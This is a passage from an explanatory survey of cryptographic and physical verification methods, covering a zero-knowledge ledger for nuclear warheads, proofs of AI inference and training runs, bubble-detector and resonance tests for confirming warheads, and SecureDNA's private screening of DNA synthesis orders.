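The host then encodes its hidden numbers in polynomials, so that all the equations become a single equation between two polynomials. The two sides are identical exactly when every original equation holds. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points (two different straight lines, for example, cross at most once), so comparing the two sides at one random point is enough. Even with tens of millions of equations, a false claim has less than one chance in 10⁶⁰ of passing if the point is chosen from 10⁷⁶ possibilities. The host also mixes in random numbers so that the values at the checked point reveal nothing about its data.

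Some systems replace the inspector's coin toss by hiding the random point inside public parameters that the parties generate beforehand. Anyone who knows the point can forge proofs, so two rival governments would each have to contribute part of it and destroy that part afterwards. Other systems derive the random choice from a hash of everything the host has committed to, so the host cannot know the choice until it has fixed its data. But the host can then test false proofs in private, and a computer can quickly try a million of them. Designers therefore aim to make the chance that any one false proof passes nearer to one in 2¹⁰⁰ than one in a million.

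### A ledger of nuclear warheads

US-Russian treaties have limited missiles, bombers and submarines, and have counted warheads only by assigning a number of warheads to each of these. The limits have not covered short-range nuclear weapons, which are small, mobile and hard to tell from conventional arms. The US government estimates that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 of them. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) propose a way to track every warhead individually without telling the other side where any of them is.

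Each warhead gets a "passport", a series of entries that record the time, the place, the warhead's status, the operation, the people responsible, the serial numbers of key components and a link to the previous entry. The system works as follows:

1. The two governments agree on the rules and exchange commitments to every warhead's initial record.
2. When a crew moves, repairs or dismantles a warhead, the host writes a new entry. It hashes each field with a secret random number, then hashes the results in pairs until a single code remains. This structure, a Merkle tree, lets the host later reveal one field and prove that it belongs to the entry without revealing the rest.
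3. The host makes a zkSNARK showing that the new entry follows lawfully from the one before, and sends it with the code. The inspector checks the proof and stores the code.
4. At agreed intervals the inspector picks stored codes and asks the host to open particular fields.

The rules come from consultations with retired American officials who had worked with both countries' warhead databases. Events must be in chronological order, journeys must stay within set time limits, and certain work must happen at designated sites. On the American side, a transfer of custody must involve two different people.

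The codes do not show which warhead they concern, and by default they also hide the number of warheads. Because that number is hidden and each proof examines only two consecutive entries for one warhead, the proofs cannot show that a stockpile is below a limit. A further proof covering the latest entry of every warhead could in principle do so, but Perry and Zhukov did not build one. Their published rules also do not stop a host from writing two successors to the same entry, which would let two warheads share one history. Zcash, a digital currency that uses similar proofs, handles the equivalent problem by requiring owners to reveal a coin's one-time serial number when they spend it.

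On a rented cloud server, the prototype took about 33 minutes to make a proof, after four and a half minutes of preparation. The proof was 384 bytes long and took 23 milliseconds to check. Perry and Zhukov calculate that with 10,000 updates a day for 30 years, the inspector would need to store only about 22 gigabytes. Making 10,000 proofs a day would take roughly 260 such servers running around the clock, a trivial expense for a nuclear-armed state.

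Much of the computation is needed because neither government trusts a hash function chosen by the other, so the system runs an American one and a Russian one on everything and joins the results. A hash designed for zero-knowledge proofs would need less than a hundredth as many equations as the American function alone. A forger has to break both functions, but using both does less to protect secrecy, because a flaw that let someone work backwards through either one could expose the records.

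Opening a field can reveal more than the host intended. In one of Perry and Zhukov's examples, Russia asks for the operation and location in a single American entry and learns that a warhead underwent maintenance at the Pantex plant in Texas. The host also reveals the link to the previous entry, and the treaty rules imply that this entry also placed the warhead at Pantex and marked it inactive. This is collateral inference, which means learning something outside the compliance claim from verification data. The timing of messages could also leak information, because the host must send a code whenever something happens. A sudden burst of codes would suggest unusual activity even if every code stayed sealed.

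An honest host can also fail to produce a proof. In another example, a blizzard delays a Russian train by 24 hours, so the journey breaks the time rule. Russia flags the entry as an exception and reveals the explanation, and the United States either accepts it or takes it to a joint commission. A cheating host could invent a blizzard, though the United States could use satellites to check the weather.

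The ledger relies on the databases each country already keeps for its own use. Perry and Zhukov argue that these are probably accurate, because errors could lead to lost or stolen weapons and because foreign intelligence agencies might notice false records. This is a good reason to believe that a government knows where its warheads are, but a weaker reason to believe that it enters all of them in the ledger.

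The design also has no physical tags, so an inspector at a bunker could ask the host to open the matching entry but could not tell whether the warhead there was the one in the passport, or whether the host had already shown the same warhead under another passport. Perry and Zhukov leave these questions to the on-site inspections and other monitoring that they expect to accompany the ledger.

There is currently no treaty for the ledger to support. New START, the last agreement limiting US and Russian strategic arsenals, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and expired on 5 February 2026. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the limits for a time, and that Washington declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin was still saying that talks on a replacement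 should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

### Proving which AI model produced an answer

The same mathematics can prove facts about a computation. A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. It produces text one word fragment, or token, at a time, mostly by multiplying large tables of numbers. A company can commit to its weights and then prove that a given answer came from them. An auditor who tested a model last month could check that the company is still running it, without holding a copy of the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help verify rules on the pace of AI development.

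These proofs are affordable because checking a multiplication can be much cheaper than doing it. Suppose the host claims that multiplying table A by table B gives table C:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

The inspector picks a random column of numbers, say r = (1, 2), and computes Br = (17, 23), then A(Br) = (63, 143). Cr is also (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the host had written 51 in place of 50, Cr would have been (63, 145). For tables with 16,384 rows and columns, this check, known as Freivalds' algorithm, takes about 5,500 times fewer multiplications than redoing the work. Modern proof systems use related but more elaborate checks.

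Freivalds' algorithm needs exact arithmetic, but AI chips round their results. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if it adds from the left, because each 4 is lost in rounding. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. The algorithm adds numbers in a different order from the chip, so an honest host would fail the check.

Most systems avoid this by producing proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) did this for Qwen2.5-32B, an openly published model with 32 billion parameters. The whole-number version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard text. Similar conversions of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic, so the loss looks tolerable. But the proof applies only to the converted model, so it is meaningful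 only if the company gives its users that version.

Progress has been fast. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a 2024 system, at 388 seconds for one inference by a 7-billion-parameter model. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, handles a 400.7-billion-parameter model that uses only 16.15 billion parameters per token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve's overhead is 70 to 95 times relative to running the model.

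| System | Parameters | Work proved | Proving time on one graphics processor | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | one inference | 388 seconds | yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | a 4,096-token sequence | 92.5 seconds, as part of an overhead of 41 to 50 times | no |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | 24 windows of 1,024 tokens | about 220 seconds | yes |

The last column matters most for inspection. A Sable proof is sound but not zero-knowledge, because it exposes some values from inside the computation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, and recommends Sable for models that are already public. FlashProve keeps the weights hidden. Its designers have a computer-checked proof that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, but the software that runs it has only had ordinary testing.

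FlashProve checks less than Sable does. By default, each proof covers one token, the model's top choice after the given window of text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. Neither setting covers the random sampling that chatbots normally use to choose between likely words, and a company could cut a reply short without failing the check. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random sampling and the point where the model stops.

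A faster approach is to check only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also tests a scheme in which the host commits to every intermediate value, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only those along one path through the network. The inspector needs 12 milliseconds to check them. But the host must also reveal the weights on that path, so repeated checks would gradually expose a secret model.

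### Proving a training run

Governments are more likely to limit the training of powerful models than individual answers. The EU's AI Act, for instance, treats general-purpose models trained with more than about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk, and companies report their own totals. Training is much harder to prove than inference because it consists of many steps that each depend on the last. Each step runs the model forwards, works backwards to find how every weight should change, and then updates the weights.

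Some "proofs of training" avoid this difficulty by proving something else. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies that a finished, committed model achieves a claimed result on a 512-token test. Proving times ranged from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof does not cover the training itself, so proving time does not depend on the length of training, and the proof could not enforce a limit on computing power.

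Proofs of the steps themselves exist only on a smaller scale. VeriLoRA, a 2026 system, took about 250 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a small add-on to a finished model with 13 billion parameters. Earlier governance research estimated that proving a complete training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose to avoid most of that cost by proving only randomly chosen pieces of a run:

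1. Before training, the host commits to its training procedure, data, starting weights and limit on total computation.
2. During each step, the host's processors hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer of the model, and the host publishes the hashes in a chain that it cannot later alter.
3. A device that the auditor controls hashes the traffic on the cables between the host's machines.
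4. The auditor picks a step and some random entries. The host reruns the step and proves in zero knowledge that those entries follow from the committed procedure and match both sets of hashes.

The proofs check the rounded arithmetic the chips actually perform, one sampled entry at a time, so it does not have to be converted to whole numbers. With 4,605 samples, a table in which 1 per cent of the entries are wrong has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of passing. But if only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the same number of samples finds an error only about 37 per cent of the time.

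Each proof also carries a running total of the computation so far and shows that it is under the declared limit. To exceed the limit secretly, a host has to use a bigger model, more data or more steps. A bigger model does not match the dimensions the host committed to. If the host trains on twice the declared data, half of its steps use undeclared examples, and seven random checks have a 99 per cent chance of finding one. Extra steps show up as extra exchanges on the network cables.

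For a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, a 2024 model that cost roughly 100 million dollars to train, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the host's extra costs to be 2 to 10 per cent. Most of this comes from making the processors add numbers in a fixed order, so that a rerun gives exactly the same result. The team measured that part at 1.6 to 8.2 per cent, but on a much smaller model and only eight processors. Proving one complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 processors and cost 14,000 dollars. A mixed programme of small and large checks would cost about 326,000 dollars, while checking only the limit on computation might cost 15,000 to 25,000 dollars.

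Nobody has built the system. Its designers think a working prototype is about three years away and list thirteen open problems. The most serious is that no one has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of training for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use. If such a proof turns out to be impractical, the design fails. The design also doesn't cover models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, training by trial and error after the initial phase, or training runs spread over several data centres. Leading developers increasingly rely on all three.

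Hardware faults are a further difficulty. The designers expect a run of this size to suffer between a hundred and a thousand silent errors, in which a chip gets a sum wrong. Such an error could make an honest host fail a check or give a dishonest host an excuse for a deliberate change. For reasons like these, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* takes as its first choice recomputation, in which an isolated machine repeats a sample of the work, and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback until they mature.

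### Records that leave things out

All of these systems start from a commitment, and a proof covers only the committed data. Suppose a host owns 1,600 warheads and enters 1,550 in the ledger. Every entry can obey the rules, every proof can pass, and every record the inspector opens can match a real warhead in a bunker. The other 50 warheads have no entries, so the inspector cannot challenge them.

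The ledger does make those 50 riskier to keep. If an inspector or a satellite finds a warhead at a place and time that no entry covers, the host cannot backdate an entry to explain it. But somebody has to find the warhead first, and the host will presumably keep it at an undeclared site.

Computation raises the same problem because a company could prove that every answer it gave an inspector came from an approved model while running a different model for the army. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put an auditor's device on the network cables because a host that produced all the evidence could invent consistent records for a run that never took place. The device monitors only the cables it is attached to, so the proofs would not cover a second run in another building.

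Neither a commitment nor an added proof guarantees that a record is true. An entry that places a warhead at Pantex may obey every treaty rule even if the container there holds a dummy, and only measuring the object would reveal this.

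## Confirming a warhead without measuring its design

A state that has promised to dismantle 500 warheads could take apart 500 fakes and keep the real ones. To rule this out, an inspector has to confirm that each sealed container holds a real warhead before the host dismantles the contents. The most direct measurements, such as a radiograph of the inside, would also reveal the design to the inspector. Another state could use the design to build smaller bombs or to look for weak points in the host's warheads.

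American officials studied the direct approach in the 1960s in a series of tests called Cloudgap. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes a 1969 report warning that demonstrating the destruction of weapons in existing plants would reveal many classified details "even at the lowest level of intrusion."

### A box with two lights

Since the early 1990s, researchers have worked on information barriers. An information barrier is a computer attached to a radiation detector. It analyses the full secret measurement but shows only a green or red light.

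The computer can check the object against a list of attributes, such as whether it contains plutonium, whether there is more than a certain mass of it, and whether it has the right mix of isotopes. (Isotopes are versions of an element whose atoms differ in weight, and only some isotopes of uranium and plutonium are good bomb material.) The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such a system from 1996 to 2002. Attributes are convenient because nobody needs a classified object to set up the test. But *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, points out that a host who knows the thresholds also knows exactly which fakes will pass. The alternative is to compare the object with a template, a recorded fingerprint of a warhead that both sides accept as real. This test is harder to cheat because the whole fingerprint has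 to match.

With either approach, the host worries that the box will store or transmit what it measures, and the inspector worries that it will show green no matter what is in front of it. If the inspector takes the box away afterwards to examine it, its memory may still hold the design, but if the host keeps it, the host has the time and privacy to alter it.

Opening the box would not settle the matter either, because its chips are likely to contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, far too small for X-ray imaging to resolve (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*). *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) suggests using computers from the 1980s, whose larger parts are easier to check. But Kowitt and colleagues note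 that an old computer still runs stored software that somebody has to authenticate.

### Topping up a count to an agreed number

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed comparing warheads without ever recording the secret measurement, so there would be nothing to hide behind a barrier. They had earlier explained the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags that hold the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and pours the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs, counts the marbles and finds that the buckets in each pair match, so he can be fairly confident that the tenth pair matches too. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets, and Bob counts again. If the totals are equal, the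 bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob cannot work out that number because he does not know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

In the warhead version, bubbles take the place of marbles. A bubble detector is a glass tube of gel containing thousands of tiny droplets of a liquid that is above its boiling point but has not boiled. A fast neutron that strikes a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, which stays in place, so bubbles accumulate over several exposures. The detector has no electronics to tamper with or eavesdrop on. Applying pressure turns the bubbles back into droplets.

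Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, describe the procedure, which later work by the group refined:

1. The inspector picks a warhead at random from a site where the host has deployed them. This is the reference item. It travels in a sealed container, under joint guard, to the place where the host has brought the warheads it is offering for dismantlement.
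2. The two sides agree on a number, N_max, which is the count a detector would reach if nothing stood between it and the neutron source.
3. The inspector announces the angles and detector positions to test. The host knows its own design, so it can work out how many bubbles a real warhead will add at each position. In private, it exposes each detector to enough neutrons to make up the difference from N_max, and then covers the detectors so that nobody can see the bubbles.
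4. The host presents one set of preloaded detectors for each item, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which item.
5. A generator fires neutrons through each item into its detectors, while both sides monitor the generator's output with their own instruments.
6. The two sides count the bubbles. If an item matches the reference, every detector should be close to N_max.

The preloads form a negative of the warhead's radiograph, and the exposure adds the positive. Together they make a flat grey picture. The inspector could have made the same picture alone by firing neutrons at empty detectors, so it reveals nothing about the warhead's design.

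Suppose N_max is 5,000 and a real warhead would add 2,000 bubbles at a certain position. The host preloads 3,000 bubbles, so a true item brings the total to 5,000. A false item that lets more neutrons through and adds 2,400 brings it to 5,400. Random counts like these have a standard deviation of about the square root of the expected number, here about 71, so the false total is about 5.7 standard deviations too high. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 50 million measurements. A closer imitation that added 2,100 would be only 1.4 standard deviations too high, and the inspector would need about 16 times as many bubbles to see the difference as clearly.

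A cheating host could prepare a detector with 2,600 bubbles to suit the false item. The random assignment in step 4 is meant to prevent this. With one reference and one false item, the inspector has a 50 per cent chance of giving the doctored detector to the reference. The reference's count then reaches only 4,600, while the false item's reaches 5,400.

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) calculate the host's chance of cheating undetected in larger batches. If there are ten items including the reference, the host's best plan is to fake the other nine and doctor nine sets of detectors. The cheating goes undetected if the reference gets the one honest set, a chance of 1 in 10. If the measurement also misses a mismatch 10 per cent of the time, the host's overall chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per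 cent. Three independent rounds would reduce that to under 1 per cent.

### Why the noise has to match

Even when the totals have the correct average, their scatter can reveal the design. If the host put exactly 3,000 bubbles in every preload, the totals for a true item would still average 5,000. But only the 2,000 bubbles from the exposure would vary at random, so the totals would scatter by about 45 instead of 71. After a few dozen inspections, an inspector could measure that scatter and square it to recover the secret 2,000. Doing the same at every position would reveal the radiograph.

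The host avoids this by making the preload with neutrons too, so that it varies by chance from one detector to the next. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, so their variance equals their average, and the variances of independent counts add up. The preload's variance of 3,000 and the warhead's 2,000 therefore total 5,000, the same as for a detector with nothing in front of it.

### Steel and aluminium cubes

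The first tests of the idea were computer simulations of a British calibration object made of concentric shells and containing no nuclear material. Glaser and colleagues simulated replacing one of its metals with another. When the threshold was set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of true items, readings from 60 to 65 detectors were enough to detect the substitution more than 99 per cent of the time.

Philippe and colleagues then built a small version at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They arranged two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium in a pattern under a black hood to represent the warhead. A generator fired neutrons through the cubes at a row of seven bubble detectors. Overlapping bubbles are hard to count in a photograph, so the team kept each measurement to about 120 bubbles and added ten measurements together, which gave an effective N_max of 1,191.

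The test statistic below is the sum of the seven detectors' squared deviations, each divided by its expected variance. A matching object should score about 7.

| Object under the hood | Test statistic | Probability of a score this high from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 6.60 | 0.47 |
| Left and right swapped | 453.35 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added or removed | 132.72 and 87.80 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ or less |
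| Aluminium in place of one steel cube | 17.88 | 0.013 |

The last row shows the limit of the setup. An inspector who rejected objects on that evidence would also reject about one genuine item in 77, so the team recommends a stricter criterion or repeated tests for changes this small. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues' *Experimental Demonstration of a Physical Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* reports an earlier run, with an N_max of only 154, in which single measurements sometimes missed the same change.

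The evidence that nothing leaked is weaker than the evidence that the method catches fakes. The matching pattern gave a flat result, but the variance was a little over twice the ideal value. Part of the excess came from calibrating the detectors. The rest, which depends on the object, came from the team's radiograph of the reference, which they had built from only ten exposures. A real host would have to measure its warheads much more precisely before letting an inspector see many results.

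### Telling isotopes apart

Fast neutrons behave much the same way in different isotopes of a heavy element, so an object with the right shape but the wrong isotopes might pass the bubble test. The Princeton group has considered adding lower-energy neutrons to detect such an object. In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues (2016) proposed a different measurement that uses gamma rays, which each isotope absorbs and re-emits at its own particular energies.

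A beam of gamma rays with many energies passes through the warhead and then strikes a foil made of the same kinds of material. Each isotope in the warhead absorbs some of the rays at energies specific to that isotope, so fewer of those rays are left to make the foil glow. Detectors shielded from the warhead record only the foil's glow. The host makes the foil and keeps its composition secret.

The brightness of the glow is roughly the fraction of rays that the warhead lets through multiplied by the response of the foil. A reading of 0.3 could mean 0.5 × 0.6 or 0.75 × 0.4, and an inspector who does not know the foil's response cannot tell which. If the same foil gives the same reading for the reference and for a candidate, the two probably match. The inspector also repeats the comparison at random angles, because it is hard to make a fake that matches the reference from every side.

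Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian tested this at MIT with thin plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic that represented explosives (*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, 2017). Measurements took about an hour per object, and the alarm threshold was a difference of 3 standard deviations from the template. In three comparisons with lead in place of the uranium, the readings differed by 7.9, 9.8 and 10.7 standard deviations. Replacing only half the uranium produced a difference of 4.6. A genuine object differed from its own template by 1.7, mostly because the beam changed overnight.

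Real warheads are thicker, and the isotopes used in bombs emit a weaker signal. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million would need 15 to 20 minutes per angle for one uranium design and about five hours for the hardest plutonium design.

This method is not strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the foil's glow rather than just a yes or no. Each isotope glows at several energies, and each energy gives the inspector another equation. With enough equations, the inspector might be able to solve for both the foil and the warhead. The proposed remedy is for the host to put extra plates of warhead material in the beam and keep their thickness secret. The inspector could then work out at most the combined thickness of the plates and warhead.

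Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, replaced the gamma rays with slow neutrons, which isotopes also absorb at characteristic energies. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so arrival times show which energies are missing. Using a cylinder of molybdenum and tungsten as the genuine object, they could reject wrong mixtures of the two metals after about five minutes per object. A box built to match the cylinder from the front passed at that angle but failed when they rotated it by 45 and 90 degrees.

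In this version, a layer of explosives of realistic thickness would stop all but about one in a thousand of the slow neutrons. Engel and Danagoulian therefore plan to measure only the pit, the hollow plutonium sphere at the centre of a bomb, after a crew has removed it from the weapon.

Their detector still recorded a full spectrum on digital equipment, which again raises the problem of whether the box can be trusted. Kowitt and colleagues at MIT and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have now built a box with no computer in it. Its circuit has about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or test on a bench. Only 15 of them carry the detector's raw signal. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive in time windows the parties agreed on beforehand and shows the count on a row of lights.

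The team compared neutron counts in two windows, one in which uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly and another in which the uranium absorbs few. The ratio of the first count to the second was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of about six standard deviations. As in the earlier methods, a secret foil of partly enriched uranium hid the sample's thickness.

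This is an advance on the sealed computer, but the circuit is only part of the instrument. The team has not worked out how to authenticate the detector, the power supply or the cables, or how often the parties should recheck the components. The neutron generator's output also varied by more than 15 per cent within a day, and the published result uses only the two days when it was stable.

### How to know that the reference is real

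In September 2014, specialists in cryptography, radiation detection and arms control met at Sandia National Laboratories to examine the bubble protocol. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) liked the inspector's last-minute random choice and thought it could also strengthen inspections that use other detectors. Their main objection was that the comparison shows only that the items are alike, so a set of empty containers would pass every test.

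The inspector therefore needs a reference that is certainly a warhead, often called the golden warhead. Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggest choosing it from the deployed force, since a state that mounts fakes on its missiles weakens its own deterrent. The Sandia panel replied that a host could install a few fakes in advance to deceive the inspector, and suggested picking several warheads at random from a large missile field and checking that they match. If half the missiles carried fakes, the chance that five random picks would all be fakes is about 3 per cent, and the host would have disarmed half its force. This approach seems good for weapons on alert, but it helps less with old warhead types that exist only in storage, because each design needs its own reference.

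The reference also has to stay genuine after the inspector chooses it. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a later conference paper by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, stresses that the reference must be present at every inspection, so the parties have to guard it for as long as the treaty lasts. The radio-wave room check that Tobisch and colleagues tested could help show that nobody has disturbed it between visits.

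Researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy trained a neural network on simulated measurements to recognise a real warhead without comparing it with a reference warhead (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*). They argue that templates can leak secrets and work for only one design at a time. But a network can only recognise real designs if it is trained on realistic ones, and The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) lists the use of sensitive warhead data among the project's main hurdles. The inspector would also have to trust the network's software, a problem the bubble detectors were meant to avoid.

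### How to guard the preloads

The preloads are as secret as the design. If the generator failed to fire in the worked example, the detector would still hold 3,000 bubbles, and an inspector who counted them could subtract 3,000 from 5,000 and learn that the warhead adds 2,000. Any failed test reveals part of the preload this way. Philippe and colleagues see this as a possible deterrent, since a host that cheats may expose its secrets, but an honest host with misaligned equipment takes the same risk.

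The panel also worried about errors too small to cause a failed test. Suppose a slight misalignment adds ten bubbles to one detector in every inspection. Nobody would notice them in a single inspection, where the normal scatter is 71. But over 1,000 inspections, the average would be about 4.5 standard deviations too high, and the affected positions would trace the edges of parts inside the warhead.

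Glaser and colleagues had already suggested a partial remedy that the panel also proposed. The host can shuffle the detectors before anyone counts them, so the inspector sees the totals but not where each one came from. The panel was not sure that revealing even the shuffled totals would be harmless when a test failed. It also considered letting the host see the results first, but the host could then withhold bad results, which would remove much of the benefit of the random assignment.

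Inspectors would probably want to see the equipment reject something before they trusted it, but a rejection exposes the preload. After a test, they can have the bubbles turned back into droplets and expose chosen detectors again to confirm that the detectors work. The panel suggested that inspectors might also bring a false object, but left open how to show that it had failed the test without leaking the host's secrets.

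### Whether it is safe to irradiate a weapon

Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton demonstrate a novel physical technique* lists the safety of firing neutrons or gamma rays at a live warhead as an unresolved problem. The Sandia reviews do not discuss it. Glaser and colleagues estimate that limits on neutron exposure will not significantly constrain their method, but they give no calculation.

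The gamma-ray method needs more care because its beam could heat the warhead's explosive. Vavrek and colleagues estimate a dose of about 30 gray for an hour's measurement of their thin test object. That dose would kill a person but would warm an explosive by only about 0.03 °C. The larger facility they propose would use 200 times the beam current, for up to five hours in the hardest case. If the dose rises in proportion to current and time, it would be about 1,000 times higher, enough to warm explosive in the beam by roughly 30 °C if no heat escaped. Using more detectors or measuring a partly dismantled warhead would shorten the exposure.

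Measuring only the pit keeps the beam away from the explosives, but the inspector then has to be sure that the pit came out of the warhead in question. Passive instruments need no beam, because they only record the radiation a weapon gives off by itself. However, *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)* (2024) reports that there is still no accepted passive way to check whether a sealed container holds high explosive alongside nuclear material.

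### How ready the methods are

All these methods are still at the laboratory or simulation stage.

| Work | What stood in for a warhead | What it did not test |
|---|---|---|
| Philippe and colleagues | steel and aluminium cubes | nuclear material, other angles and neutron energies |
| Vavrek and colleagues | plates of depleted uranium a few millimetres thick | bomb isotopes, realistic thickness, false shapes |
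| Engel and Danagoulian | a cylinder of molybdenum and tungsten | uranium and plutonium |
| Kowitt and colleagues | a 0.7-millimetre foil of highly enriched uranium | plutonium, realistic shapes, false shapes |
| Lyu and colleagues | simulated warheads | physical measurements |

University researchers cannot fill most of the gaps in the right-hand column because they have no access to classified shapes and little access to bomb material. Vavrek and colleagues say that nuclear weapons laboratories will have to assess how useful and secure any method is before a treaty can rely on it, and they would like both American and Russian laboratories to take part.

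A successful test would also confirm the warhead only at the time of the test, so the parties would still have to track it until a crew takes it apart. Perry and Zhukov, who designed the warhead ledger, note that physical methods often depend on specialised hardware and limited, one-time measurements. Kowitt and colleagues write that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another party.

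## Private matching and federated analysis, with DNA orders as the main use

The warhead tests compare one object with one reference. Many other checks compare a record with a long list, such as an exporter's customers with a list of suspected front companies. Both the record and the list may be secret. Private matching compares them without disclosing either, and companies that make DNA to order can already use a system that does this.

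Biologists usually design a DNA sequence on a computer, as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and order the molecule from a synthesis company. The same service could supply parts of a dangerous virus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) says that the 2002 chemical synthesis of poliovirus made this risk plain, and that private firms developed screening software for the industry a few years later. The price of synthesis has since fallen more than a thousandfold, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024). That paper cites an estimate that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, voluntarily screen about 80 per cent of the world's output.

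Conventional screening software looks for stretches of a DNA order that resemble a known hazard, and a human expert then reviews the matches. This exposes the order to more people, and customers object because a sequence may be a trade secret. Publishing the hazard list would also be unwise, because it would show attackers what screeners look for, and the list might one day include threats that only a few scientists know about. The aim is therefore to verify that no part of the order is on the list without disclosing the order or the list.

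### How SecureDNA compares two secrets

Baum and colleagues, biologists and cryptographers from the United States, China, Europe and Israel, designed a free system called SecureDNA. Its software cuts each order into overlapping fragments of fixed lengths. A 200-letter order, for example, contains 171 fragments of 30 letters. The hazard list consists of fragments of the same lengths, including predicted variants of them, so the system only has to look for exact matches.

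Hashing both sets of fragments and comparing the codes would not keep the fragments secret, for the same reason a bare hash would not hide the coordinates of the Isfahan plant. Anyone could hash every fragment of every published genome and see which codes matched. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this, but only if neither side holds the key. With the key, a synthesis company could test guesses about the hazard list, and a database operator could decode the orders.

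SecureDNA therefore gives the key to a separate keyserver, which applies the key to fragments it cannot read. The steps below use small numbers, and each result is the remainder after division by 23.

1. The company's software converts a fragment into a number by a public rule. Suppose the number is 3.
2. The software blinds it by choosing a secret random number, say 4, and computing 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12. It sends 12 to the keyserver.
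3. The keyserver raises 12 to the power of its secret key, 7, and returns the result, 16.
4. The software removes the blinding by raising 16 to the power 3, which gives 2. This works because powers of these numbers repeat every 11 steps, so raising to the power 4 and then 3 (12 in all) is the same as raising to the power 1.
5. The software sends 2 to the database, which looks for it among hazard fragments that have gone through the same process.

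The final result, 2, is the same as if the keyserver had applied its key directly to the fragment, since 3⁷ also leaves a remainder of 2. But the keyserver received only 12, which any other fragment could also have produced with a different random number. The company never receives the key. With numbers this small, it could find the key by trial and error, but the real system uses a mathematical group too large for that to be feasible.

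The scientists who add hazards to the list blind them in the same way, so the database operator holds a table of transformed fragments and does not need to know what they are.

### Splitting the key

A corrupt keyserver could still apply the key to every likely fragment and use the results to decode both the orders and the hazard list. SecureDNA reduces this risk by dividing the key among several servers using Shamir secret sharing.

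The method works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose there are three servers and any two should be able to do the work. The designer picks a line whose value at zero is the key, 7, such as 7 + 6x. Each server's share is the remainder when the line's value at x = 1, 2 or 3 is divided by 11, so the shares are 2, 8 and 3. A server can't rule out any key from its own share alone. Two servers could recover the key. For example, twice the first share minus the second is 4 − 8 = −4, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11.

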